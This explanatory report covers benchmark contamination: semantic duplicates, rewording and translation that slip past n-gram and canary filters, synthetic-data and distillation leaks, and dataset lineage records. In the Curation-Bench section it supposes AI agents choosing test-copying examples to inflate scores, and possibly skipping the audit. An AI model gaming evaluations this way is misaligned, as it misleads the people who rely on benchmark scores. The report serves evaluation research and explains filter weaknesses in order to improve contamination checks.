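An exposure count mostly finds copies of an item's wording, but a model can also learn from a training text that poses the same problem in other words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls such a text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. The table compares four training texts with the ferry question.

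| Training text | Kind | Is learning to solve it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry question, word for word | Verbatim copy | Yes, and a text search finds it |
| "A bus stalled three times in March. Mechanics found sand in the fuel line. The bus's own tank was clean, but the operator had just changed fuel depot. Where did the sand get in?" | Semantic duplicate | Yes, though it shares almost no wording |
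| "The Orrin ferry kept losing power after a change of fuel supplier. Why might that be?" | Loose paraphrase | Not necessarily, because it omits the seawater and the sound tanks |
| A news report on how seawater damages ferry engines | Same topic | No |

The definition of a semantic duplicate is not symmetric. One item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks whether two lists have an element in common. A training exercise that asks for all the common elements is a semantic duplicate of that item, because anyone who can list them can also say whether there are any. If the test item asked for all the common elements and the training exercise asked only whether there were any, the exercise would not be a semantic duplicate.

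Two problems can also look unrelated but need the same algorithm. Another MBPP item asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training exercise asks for the largest sum of any stretch in a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second.

The line between duplication and ordinary practice is hard to draw. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) compare a GSM8K test question about the ages of Emil's family with a training question about Diane that has the same structure but different numbers. They leave open whether this is contamination.

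### Training on reworded tests

Yang and colleagues used a strong model to reword benchmark questions until an n-gram filter no longer detected them, then fine-tuned small models on the reworded questions and none of the originals. With this training, a 13-billion-parameter model matched the best model of the time. Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 per cent on GSM8K. CodeLlama 13B rose from 36.0 to 81.1 per cent on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0.

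This was close to a worst case, because the MMLU models were trained on the reworded test set 16 times. Less exposure sometimes has no such effect, as with the paraphrased MMLU questions in the Hubble experiments.

Yang and colleagues also tested detectors on pairs of MMLU questions, half of them rewordings and half random pairs. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines missed duplicates and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. A 10-gram search scored 0 on both reworded and translated questions. Their own method, which finds the most similar training texts and has GPT-4 compare each one with the test item, scored at least 0.94, although random pairs are easy to reject.

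Real training data also contained reworded test questions. For example, one MATH test question is how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and one question in the official MATH training set is how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11. The method found such matches for 79 of the 5,000 test questions.

### The AIME questions in Claude Opus 4.5's training data

Reworded test items can get past a developer's filters, as one AIME question shows. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the correct answer, 237, after faulty working. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the model is very unlikely to have guessed it.

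Rewording a question can defeat all three filters Anthropic applied. The reworded question no longer matches exactly, and a person rewording it has no reason to copy a canary string. The filter that measures overlap in 20-token runs is also easy to evade. Suppose a page contains only a 60-token question, which has 41 such runs. Changing the 20th and 40th tokens breaks 40 of them, so the overlap falls to about 2 per cent, below the 40 per cent threshold.

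The official solutions and model-written answers that remained in the data are even harder to catch. They can reveal the answer without quoting much of the question, so a filter that recognized every rewording of the question could still miss them.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

The *Soft Contamination* researchers measured how common semantic duplicates are in the training data of Olmo 3. They searched a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining and midtraining data and all of the post-training data for the Instruct version. The search had three steps:

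1. Convert every text and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the embeddings are.
2. For each test item, take 100 matches from the most similar 0.1 per cent of texts in each of five datasets.
3. Have Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each match is a duplicate, then have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro check those it flags.

Similarity alone would not have been enough to identify duplicates. Even among the closest matches, with a similarity above 0.8, only 60 to 85 per cent were duplicates.

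Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9 per cent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries.

The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognized at least 96 per cent of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training text posed a more general problem, the judge missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 16.5 per cent of the MBPP duplicates. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5 per cent of non-duplicates. Because the judge missed more than it wrongly flagged, the researchers call their prevalence figures lower bounds.

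This does not follow for CodeForces, because non-duplicates far outnumber duplicates there. With 468 problems and up to 500 matches each, the judge may have classified as many as 234,000 pairs, of which 1,150 were confirmed as duplicates. A false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent could produce that many false duplicates, and a small hand-labelled sample cannot rule out a rate that low. The second check probably removed many errors, but the published error rates appear to describe only the first judge. The MBPP result is more reliable, since about 40 per cent of the sampled matches were duplicates.

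The researchers also sorted the confirmed pairs by type.

| How the training text relates to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

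Copies, paraphrases and translations make up only 27 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 30 per cent of the MBPP pairs. The largest group is pairs of different problems that the same algorithm solves. Programmers learn by practising on such problems, and recognizing that a known algorithm fits a new problem is part of what CodeForces tests. The 76 per cent figure is therefore not the share of problems whose answers had leaked.

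### How much the filters catch

The researchers rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: matching 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: matching 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
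| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

A text filter cannot be expected to catch a different problem that uses the same algorithm. But even if every CodeForces pair that GPT-4's filter caught was a copy, paraphrase or translation, the filter would have missed three quarters of the pairs of those kinds. That share may be too high, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed some easily caught duplicates before the search began.

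Some developers still rely on matching words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes an 8-gram search that gives more weight to rare phrases. At most 0.026 per cent of the documents in any dataset matched a benchmark. Even a small share of documents can affect many test items, and this search would miss most paraphrases.

Others add an embedding search. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used one on the mathematics and science benchmarks most prone to leakage, and its developers read the closest matches themselves. They removed 4,187 training examples in all, and they acknowledge that such filters cannot rule out every leak.

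*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a fuller procedure for NVIDIA's post-training data. The developers use n-grams and embeddings to shortlist possible matches, and a model then judges whether each is a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer or method, or harmless. To test the model, they altered benchmark questions in 13 ways, from typing errors to translations. It caught 87.5 per cent of the altered Terminal-Bench questions and 79.1 per cent of those from GPQA Diamond, with one false alarm. The procedure removed 0.09 per cent of the training examples, which matched 6.0 per cent of all the benchmark questions.

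That is far below the rates for MBPP and CodeForces, but NVIDIA checked different benchmarks and removed only severe cases. A statement that training data are "decontaminated" therefore needs to include a definition of a match.

### SoftMatcha 2

Outsiders can also search public text while allowing for some rewording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) presents a search engine that finds similar phrases among 1.4 trillion tokens, usually in under 0.3 seconds. A search for "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympic gold medallist" and "olympics silver medalist".

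The program represents each word as a vector, with similar vectors for words with related meanings. It builds possible matches one word at a time and drops any phrase that never occurs in the collection, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. A phrase's similarity score stays close to that of its worst-matching word. For example, "gold" and "bronze" score 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" score 0.85, while the phrases "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62.

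To look for contamination, Yoneda and colleagues cut test questions into strings of 10 tokens. They flagged a question if at least 80 per cent of its strings had a match with a similarity of 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, and the softer search added 36. Yoneda and colleagues read all 36 and judged 29 to be real:

- 18 had small changes in wording or punctuation. An MMLU question about direct current appeared as a complete sentence that gave the answer, with the word "in" added.
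- 11 had the same template with different numbers. A MATH question gives the sum and difference of two numbers as 25 and 11 and asks for the larger. The web version used 139 and 19, and a worked solution followed.

The softer search found only about 9 per cent more contaminated questions. This is consistent with the much higher rates in Olmo 3's data, because SoftMatcha 2 compares words in order. It cannot match "U.S." with "United States", and it would not connect the stalled bus with the ferry. An exposure count from this search is a better estimate of lightly edited copies, but a poor estimate of semantic duplicates.

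### Gains on items the model has not seen

*Soft Contamination* then tested how training on semantic duplicates affects scores. The study split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the training examples. The study also tested each fine-tuned model on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything more general.

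The researchers made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR's stories come from logic trees that set out the evidence against each suspect, so a program could write a new story from the same tree or change branches that did not affect the solution. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles, and the researchers reworded the clues, reordered them or moved them to a new subject. For MBPP, a model wrote new task descriptions and different working programs. The table gives the change in score in percentage points.

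| Training material | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, new stories with many branches changed | +21.5 | +21.9 | +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| ZebraLogic, all three changes | −8.9 | −8.5 | +0.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
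| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

The model improved just as much on the half of MuSR it had not seen, but not on the related benchmark. The researchers call this shallow generalization. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates did not produce this gain.

The other two benchmarks support this account less well. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles did not help, though Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles. Semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised scores more on HumanEval, the related benchmark, than on MBPP itself, so the gain was not specific to MBPP. Even the MuSR comparison is weak, because the related benchmark may have been too hard to reveal any improvement. Olmo 3 scored only 28 per cent on it, and guessing would give about 24 per cent.

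Part of the MuSR gain probably came from imitating a better solver. Olmo 3 reached about 87 per cent with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 91.6 per cent on MuSR, and about 82 per cent with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0 per cent.

### A test at realistic rates

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in ordinary training, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are to design a more realistic test. About 40 per cent of the matches sampled for MBPP from the most similar 0.1 per cent of texts were duplicates. They therefore estimated four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004).

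The researchers applied this rate to half of MuSR. Four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries replaced 500 of the 10,000 ordinary examples. The table gives accuracy on the other half after ten passes through the data.

| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

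Semantic duplicates raised scores on the unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points, and all three differences were statistically significant. The Olmo 3 result is the least convincing, because the duplicates produced no gain after five passes and part of the later gap came from a drop in the score of the model without duplicates, from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent.

Calling the dose "realistic" is also an overstatement. The researchers took the rate from MBPP, which asks for simple programs that are common in code, and applied it to MuSR, for which they found no natural duplicates. As a result, one training example in 20 was a murder mystery from MuSR's own generator. An appendix mentions only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among some 350 million texts, a rate over a thousand times lower, although this probably counts only the matches that the judge checked.

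The researchers acknowledge several other limits. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned small adapters instead of whole models, and the effect may differ in pretraining. They could search only an open model's training data, and they expect commercial training sets to contain more duplicates. They also discuss the objection that developers may want to cover every common task in training, in which case shallow generalization would do no harm. They reply that developers should then say so, because readers take a benchmark score as evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

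### A field for the item's family

These results show that comparing scores on seen and unseen items can understate the effect of exposure, even when a perfect record labels every item correctly. The Olmo 3 model fine-tuned on copies of half the MuSR mysteries scored 87.9 per cent on that half and 87.3 on the other. An evaluator who compared the two would conclude that exposure had added 0.6 points, although fine-tuning had added more than 21 points to the score on each half.

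The label "unseen" is correct here, but the score still overstates the model's general reasoning because the model practiced on copies of other mysteries from the same generator. It could have gained just as much from newly generated mysteries that matched no test item, and the exposure count for each item would then be zero.

A record therefore needs a field for the item's family, meaning the template, generator or narrow task type it shares with other items. The ferry question shares a fault-finding template with 11 others, so its entry might read: "Fault-finding template, 12 items. On 1 July 2026, close variants of four were public." An evaluator could then compare scores across whole families, or keep all 12 items private. The researchers also recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one if the model scores well above chance on it.

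### Translated items

Translation removes nearly all the wording that an n-gram search could match. Llama 2 13B scored 80.9 per cent on MMLU after Yang and colleagues trained it on the test's questions and options in Chinese. A detector missed nearly all the translated questions when its embedding model was not built for Chinese, but did much better with a multilingual model.

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus increasing amounts of the MMLU test set in Arabic. All four scored higher on the English test. Mistral 7B went from 57.7 to 69.0 per cent, and Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3 to 58.1. The experiment had no comparison group that trained on other Arabic multiple-choice questions, so some of the gain may have come from extra practice with the format. Results were mixed on XQuAD, where the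 model reads a passage that contains the answer.

English-language detectors mostly missed the exposure. A refined version of Min-K% had AUCs between 0.33 and 0.44 on MMLU, worse than guessing. Abbas and colleagues therefore asked each question in English, Arabic and French and counted how often the model chose the same option in all three. Random guessing would do so 1 time in 16. For Qwen3, agreement rose from 9 to 80 per cent when half the test set was in the training data. But agreement hardly changed for Mistral, which had gained the most, and a model that can answer a question correctly without having seen it should also choose the same option in each language. Abbas and colleagues do not present high agreement as proof of contamination.

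Contamination can also carry over from English to other languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) cites evidence that training on an English test set inflates scores on its translations. This matters most for languages with only one benchmark, which is often a translation. The record of a translated item should therefore identify the original item and include the original's exposure.

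Large translated training sets make such searches more important. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) presents a trillion-token collection of machine-translated text in 36 languages. The released text is not decontaminated. In a controlled comparison, removing n-gram matches from the English source text made no consistent difference to scores, but such a filter would have left paraphrases in both the filtered and unfiltered versions.

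### Paraphrasing a benchmark to protect it

If rewording a test item can get it past a filter, it might also prevent a model from answering it from memory. Evaluators have a financial reason to try this, since the 448 questions in GPQA cost over $120,000 to write. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* tested 20 ways of updating an old benchmark on ten models and five benchmarks. The team fine-tuned each model on the original questions, then tested it on the updated ones.

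A good update should have high fidelity and high resistance. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the update. Resistance is the share of updated questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination. Comparing total scores is not enough. If a model answers questions 1 and 2 of five correctly in the original, and 4 and 5 in the update, it scores 40 per cent both times, but fidelity is 0.2 because only question 3 has the same result.

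The table gives average results for MMLU after three passes of training on the test set.

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.854 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| Six changes to the question and options | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New questions on related facts | 0.655 | 0.965 |

When the questions were left unchanged, contamination changed the result on 14.8 per cent of them. Replacing words with synonyms reduced this only to 14.1 per cent. Combining six kinds of changes reduced it to 11.1 per cent, but also changed an uncontaminated model's results on nearly a third of the questions. Heavy rewriting can also introduce errors. For example, a question about the age at which people can vote was rewritten to ask about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

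No method that kept a question's meaning was significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged across all five benchmarks, though some worked well in particular cases. For example, translating RepliQA, which asks about invented people and places, into Chinese raised resistance from 0.597 to 0.959. The models had apparently learned the invented facts in a way that they could not use in Chinese.

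Light paraphrasing is therefore a poor defence, while heavier changes partly create a new test. Evaluators who make heavier changes need to run a clean model on both versions to separate the effect of memorization from that of added difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 per cent on the original tasks to 68.0 on the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8 to 62.5. These drops may reflect training aimed at the familiar tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder.

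## Synthetic training data

Models now produce much of the reworded text that contamination filters miss. Developers use them to rewrite web pages, invent exercises and write solutions, then train other models on the output. A test item can enter this synthetic data without anyone copying it.

### Four ways to make it

The simplest method is to rewrite web pages. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) describe how they made FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. A program takes a page from a filtered crawl, adds an instruction and sends both to a model. They tested instructions such as turning the page into a table, a tutorial, a list of frequently asked questions, or a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. In most of their experiments, they trained models on an equal mix of rewritten and ordinary pages.

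A second method expands a set of seed questions. The developer shows a model some of these and asks for harder versions, versions with different numbers, or new questions that combine two of them. A program or another model then checks the answers and removes near-copies.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher, which is usually larger. The developer collects prompts, records the teacher's answers and trains the student to imitate them. A developer that can run the teacher on its own machines can also train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the chosen token alone.

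Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a program can grade, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical answer. Developers take these from existing collections, turn multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, or generate puzzles with a program.

The table shows what typically happens to an item record in each pipeline.

| Pipeline | What survives of the item record | Why the canary disappears |
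|---|---|---|
| Rewriting pages | Nothing, unless the program stores the page's address | The instruction asks for the page's content, and a random string has none |
| Expanding seeds | Nothing, unless the program stores the seed's identifier | Only the question and answer go into the prompt |
| Distillation | Nothing | The student trains on the teacher's answers, not on the teacher's training data |
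| Reinforcement-learning tasks | The reference answer, and sometimes the name of a collection | The grader needs only the task and the answer |

A canary search can still protect the first two pipelines if the developer runs it on the original pages and seeds.

### One item, two generations

Suppose the ferry benchmark's file goes online on 15 April 2026 with its canary string in the header. Company A does not filter its training data for canary strings. Its model has a training cutoff of 31 August and trains on both the file and the inquiry's report.

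In October, company B asks A's model for 10,000 fault-finding puzzles with solutions. One of them reads: "The Maren lifeboat stalled three times in a fortnight. The crew found rainwater in the fuel line. The boat's own tank had no leaks, but the crew had started buying diesel from another depot. Where did the rainwater get in?" The solution is "At the depot, before delivery." B trains its own model on the puzzles. B has never downloaded the ferry benchmark, and its web data ends on 31 January 2026.

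An auditor who searched B's data for the ferry question would find no canary and no matching hash. The longest run of words the two questions share is three words long. The ferry question's exposure count would not change, because B's puzzles are not on the web.

The dates would also mislead the auditor. B's stated cutoff is before the editor wrote the ferry question, so direct contamination appears to be ruled out, but A's model could have passed on anything it learned up to the end of August. For a student model, the relevant date is the latest cutoff among the student and all the models that generated its training data.

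*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) calls this indirect contamination. It is hard to establish in a particular case. Contaminated fuel is an old idea for a puzzle, so A's model might have written the lifeboat puzzle without training on the ferry question. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) sorts contaminated synthetic data into exact copies, paraphrases, examples on closely similar topics, and examples that follow a benchmark's patterns of reasoning. The lifeboat puzzle fits the last group, but so do many ordinary practice problems.

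### ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data

Sometimes a test item reaches the training tasks unchanged. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic's 1,000 puzzles appeared word for word, with their solutions, in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Among puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger, the share was at least 70 per cent. The Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score for this model and has since fixed the error.

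The model scored 18 per cent on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4 per cent after training on preferred and less preferred responses, and 32.9 per cent after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copied puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first rise to better reasoning. They attribute the second rise to the copied puzzles but did not test this, and reinforcement learning on other tasks could also have helped.

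The second rise equals 45 puzzles. Even if all 45 were among the roughly 495 copied ones, the model gained only one in 11 of the puzzles it trained on. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning uses the stored solution to mark the model's attempts and does not train the model to write it out. Comparing copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size, before and after this stage, would give a better estimate of the effect.

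### Leaks inherited from earlier datasets

Developers often build training sets from other training sets, so a leak in one can spread to many. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang et al., 2026) traced 83 popular post-training datasets to their sources, then to the sources of those sources, and produced a graph of 430 datasets with 971 links. Mathematics datasets had the longest chains, with an average depth of almost three.

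Nineteen datasets were found to contain leaked benchmark items. Two of these, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, included problems taken directly from Omni-MATH, an olympiad mathematics benchmark, and contained 79.5 and 58.0 per cent of it respectively. Caco-1.3M, a later dataset built partly from these two, contained 38.0 per cent of Omni-MATH, although its creators had not added the benchmark themselves. *OpenDataArena* (2025) had already warned that developers use such contaminated datasets as "high-quality" seeds for new ones.

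In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1.45 million problems used for reinforcement learning and traced over 99.7 per cent of them to 20 original sources. They also found 36,148 instances with at least 90 per cent similarity to items in mathematics benchmarks. Many differed from the benchmark item only in formatting. They saw many more leaks at around 80 per cent similarity, especially where someone had turned a multiple-choice question into an open one.

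Removing the leaked problems did not lower scores overall. Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on two datasets, with and without the leaked problems. In all four comparisons, the average score over seven mathematics benchmarks was 0.2 to 1.7 points higher without the leaked problems. Scores on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, fell in three of the four comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. The team left MATH-500 out of the average because they had used it to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

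These results are evidence that a small number of leaked problems added little at this stage. Qwen3's scores may still be contaminated, because its earlier training data are private and may have included the same problems. Removing those problems from the last stage would not undo any earlier exposure.

### What passes from teacher to student

In the Omni-MATH case, the problems themselves moved from one dataset to the next. Distillation can pass on knowledge of a test when the student's training data contain none of its questions, as Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, showed in a deliberate experiment:

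1. They trained a teacher on the test questions and answers of GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, until it scored 95 per cent.
2. They ran the teacher on questions from MedMCQA, the set of Indian medical entrance questions, and saved its output scores, from which a model computes its probabilities.
3. They trained a student on the MedMCQA questions to match those scores.
4. They tested the student on GPQA Diamond.

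Both models were tiny, two-layer versions of BERT, an early language model. The student scored 73.9 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent after ordinary training on medical or reading-comprehension questions and 25 per cent for guessing. Almost all of the student's advantage therefore came from the teacher's exposure. Even when the teacher's output had only a tenth of the weight in training, the student scored 48.5 per cent.

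Similarity between the two sets of questions cannot explain much of this. When Mansurov and colleagues replaced MedMCQA with RACE, a set of English reading-comprehension questions, the student still scored 69.2 per cent. The effect was weaker in newer models. A Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion parameters scored 39.4 per cent with MedMCQA, although its teacher had scored 100 per cent on the test.

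Student models that learn from a commercial teacher model usually get only its written answers. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA, then had each teacher write either answers to 3,000 unrelated general questions or 3,000 sequences of numbers. Four students trained on this text. Their average score on GPQA Diamond rose from 26.3 to 31.1 per cent with the answers and to 29.4 per cent with the number sequences.

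Some of that gain might have come from the extra training alone, so the team repeated the experiment on one student, Qwen3-0.6B, with a teacher that had not trained on GPQA.

| Text the student trained on | Gain with clean teacher | Gain with GPQA-trained teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions | 0.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Number sequences | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

With 198 questions, a difference of 1.5 points is three questions, and 5.1 points is ten. The standard error of a single score is about 3 points, and the team ran most conditions only once. The result for written answers is suggestive because all four students improved, but the evidence for number sequences is weak. An effect from number sequences would also be surprising when the student and teacher differ in size, because earlier work on such sequences found that a trait passed only between models with the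 same base model.

The students' GPQA gain may reflect skill at that type of question as well as leaked answers. In a parallel experiment, the teacher trained on the training questions of ARC-Challenge but never on its test questions. Qwen3-0.6B still gained 8.0 points more on the test when trained on this teacher's written answers than when trained on a clean teacher's, so skill at a type of question can evidently pass from teacher to student. A teacher trained on science questions from outside GPQA would help separate the two effects.

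Private benchmarks offer another way to check for leakage. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* describes a small DeepSeek model trained on problems that a stronger model wrote. The stronger model could have memorized the public sources behind two of the test sets. The small model improved by 5.6 and 5.9 points on those sets, and by 5.7 points on TPBench, a private benchmark written by people. If leaked material had caused much of the improvement, the gains on the first two should have been larger. This comparison tests only the effect of the synthetic problems, because anything the small model had already memorized would have raised its scores both before and after training.

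### Lineage records for training data

A benchmark author's record cannot show when an item ends up in synthetic data, but the developer could keep a lineage record of what each synthetic example came from and which model wrote it. The table compares two invented examples, the first generated from an editor's seed question and the second from an instruction alone.

| Field | Example with a seed | Example without a seed |
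|---|---|---|
| Seed | Puzzle 14 in a public collection, version 2 | None |
| Generator | Company A's model, exact version | The same |
| Generator's cutoff | 31 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Instruction | "Write a harder version of this puzzle" | "Write a fault-finding puzzle" |
| Date generated | 12 October 2026 | 12 October 2026 |
| Check of the seed | Matches an item in the ferry benchmark | Not possible |
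| Flag | Derived from a test item | Unknown |

If someone finds that a seed copies a test item, a program can flag every example derived from that seed, directly or indirectly. Its main advantage over a text search is that it works even when the wording has changed.

Such a flag means only that an example needs checking. If a page about marine engines quoted the ferry question, a tutorial based on that page would also be flagged, even if it covered only how to change a filter. Flagging whole datasets is even less precise. Caco-1.3M would get the same flag as DeepScaleR despite containing about half as much of Omni-MATH.

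For this to work, developers would have to keep seed identifiers through every step. When they remove duplicates, if two identical examples have different seeds, the remaining copy has to keep both identifiers, or a flag on one seed may be lost. Developers would also need to save the generator's exact version and the instruction, and to search seeds for test items before generating anything. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes a seed check in which researchers turned written text into synthetic speech, then searched the original text for test questions using runs of 6 to 13 tokens.

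Where developers have not kept such records, outsiders can reconstruct some of the history. One way is to use documentation, as Li and colleagues did. Their AI agents read each dataset's description, code repository, blog posts and paper, and separated the sources its creators had used from those they had only mentioned. The agents recorded the evidence for each link and how confident they were in it. They dropped any supposed source newer than the dataset, passed doubtful links to a person, and repeated the process for each source they found. This method works even when the source material has been heavily rewritten, but it misses any source that the creators left out of the documentation.

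Huang and colleagues compared the problems themselves, hashing each one and searching the datasets in order of release for its first appearance. For problems without an exact match, they used embeddings to find similar ones and checked the candidates by hand. They then added missing sources and repeated the search until fewer than 1 per cent of the problems were unexplained. This method needs no documentation, but it could miss a seed problem that a model had thoroughly rewritten.

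Neither approach can trace the second example in the table, because text that a teacher model reproduces from memory has no listed seed. B can record only the teacher's cutoff and anything A has disclosed about test items in the teacher's training data. An evaluator could cautiously treat B's model as exposed to everything public before the teacher's cutoff, but that would mark nearly every public benchmark as possibly contaminated. A's model may also have been trained on the output of another teacher.

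The gap is probably smallest for rewritten pages, because the original page supplies most of the content. Small generators may narrow the gap further, since they memorize less from the same number of copies of a text. Niklaus and colleagues found that generators with about 1 billion parameters generally worked as well as ones with up to 27 billion, so a developer might lose little by using a small one.

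### Curation-Bench's audit

Developers may also hand the choice of training data to AI agents, which makes automatic checks more important. Curation-Bench, released in June 2026, tests how well agents do this work. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, describe its main task. An agent builds a set of 10,000 training examples from a pool of about 665,000, most of them images with text. A fixed program trains a model on the set and returns its scores on eight benchmarks, and the agent tries again. An agent could raise the scores by choosing examples that copy the tests, so the benchmark includes an audit:

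1. Join each question to its answer, in both the training set and the tests. Convert the text to lower case and remove punctuation and extra spaces.
2. Find exact matches by comparing hashes.
3. Find near-duplicates, meaning pairs whose 8-word runs have a similarity of at least 0.8.
4. Calculate the rate of each kind of match for each benchmark.

| Result | Exact matches | Near-duplicates | What happens |
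|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | At least 10% | Or at least 20% | The agent has to change its selection |
| Warning | At least 5% | Or at least 10% | The submission goes ahead with a notice |
| Clean | Below 5% | And below 10% | The submission goes ahead |

The first step handles the curly apostrophes and line breaks that disrupted the web search for the ferry question. But the audit still misses reworded text, which matters because the agents may rewrite examples as well as select them. Changing "filter" to "strainer" and "Monday" to "Tuesday" in the ferry question leaves 63 per cent of the 8-word runs in the question and answer intact, well below the threshold.

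The thresholds are also generous. If the rates are shares of each benchmark's questions, as the description suggests, a training set could contain exact copies of 49 out of 1,000 test questions and still count as clean. Copies of 5 per cent of the questions could raise the score of a model that would otherwise get 33 per cent by as much as 3.3 points. The best agent's average lead over the best random selection was 1.2 points. Nothing in the results suggests that copies produced this lead, and training once on a single copy of each question would probably add far less than the maximum. But the audit is not strict enough to rule out a 1.2-point effect.

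Kang and colleagues also leave unclear whether an agent can skip the audit. They say in one place that every submission must pass it before training, but in another that an agent "may" run it.

### When a model writes the benchmark

Models write test items as well as training data. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote items for FormationEval. A model tested on items it generated may repeat the answer key's mistakes and get credit for them. The same risk applies to related models, including student models trained on the generator's output.

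The record should give the generator's training cutoff, the instruction it was given and the date of generation, in addition to its version and source text, which belong in the source field. It should also state what each model did. A model that wrote the answers may score too high. If the author used a model to screen the questions and kept only those it got wrong, that model will score too low.

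Many open-ended benchmarks use a model as a judge to decide which of two answers is better, which adds another problem. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2025) found that judges tend to favour student models trained on data from a related generator. The study covered three relationships: the generator and judge are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. The student has learned the generator's habits of style and emphasis, which the judge shares. The score can therefore be too high even when no test item has leaked, the exposure count is zero and the dates are safe.

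An evaluator can look for preference leakage by changing the judge. Suppose student A learned from generator A and student B from generator B, and both answer the same 500 questions. Judge A prefers student A's answer 60 per cent of the time, and judge B prefers it 46 per cent of the time. Both judges see the same answers, so the 14-point gap must come from the judges. It could be preference leakage, or one judge might give more weight to accuracy and the other to brevity. Human graders, or a judge unrelated to either generator, could help distinguish these explanations.

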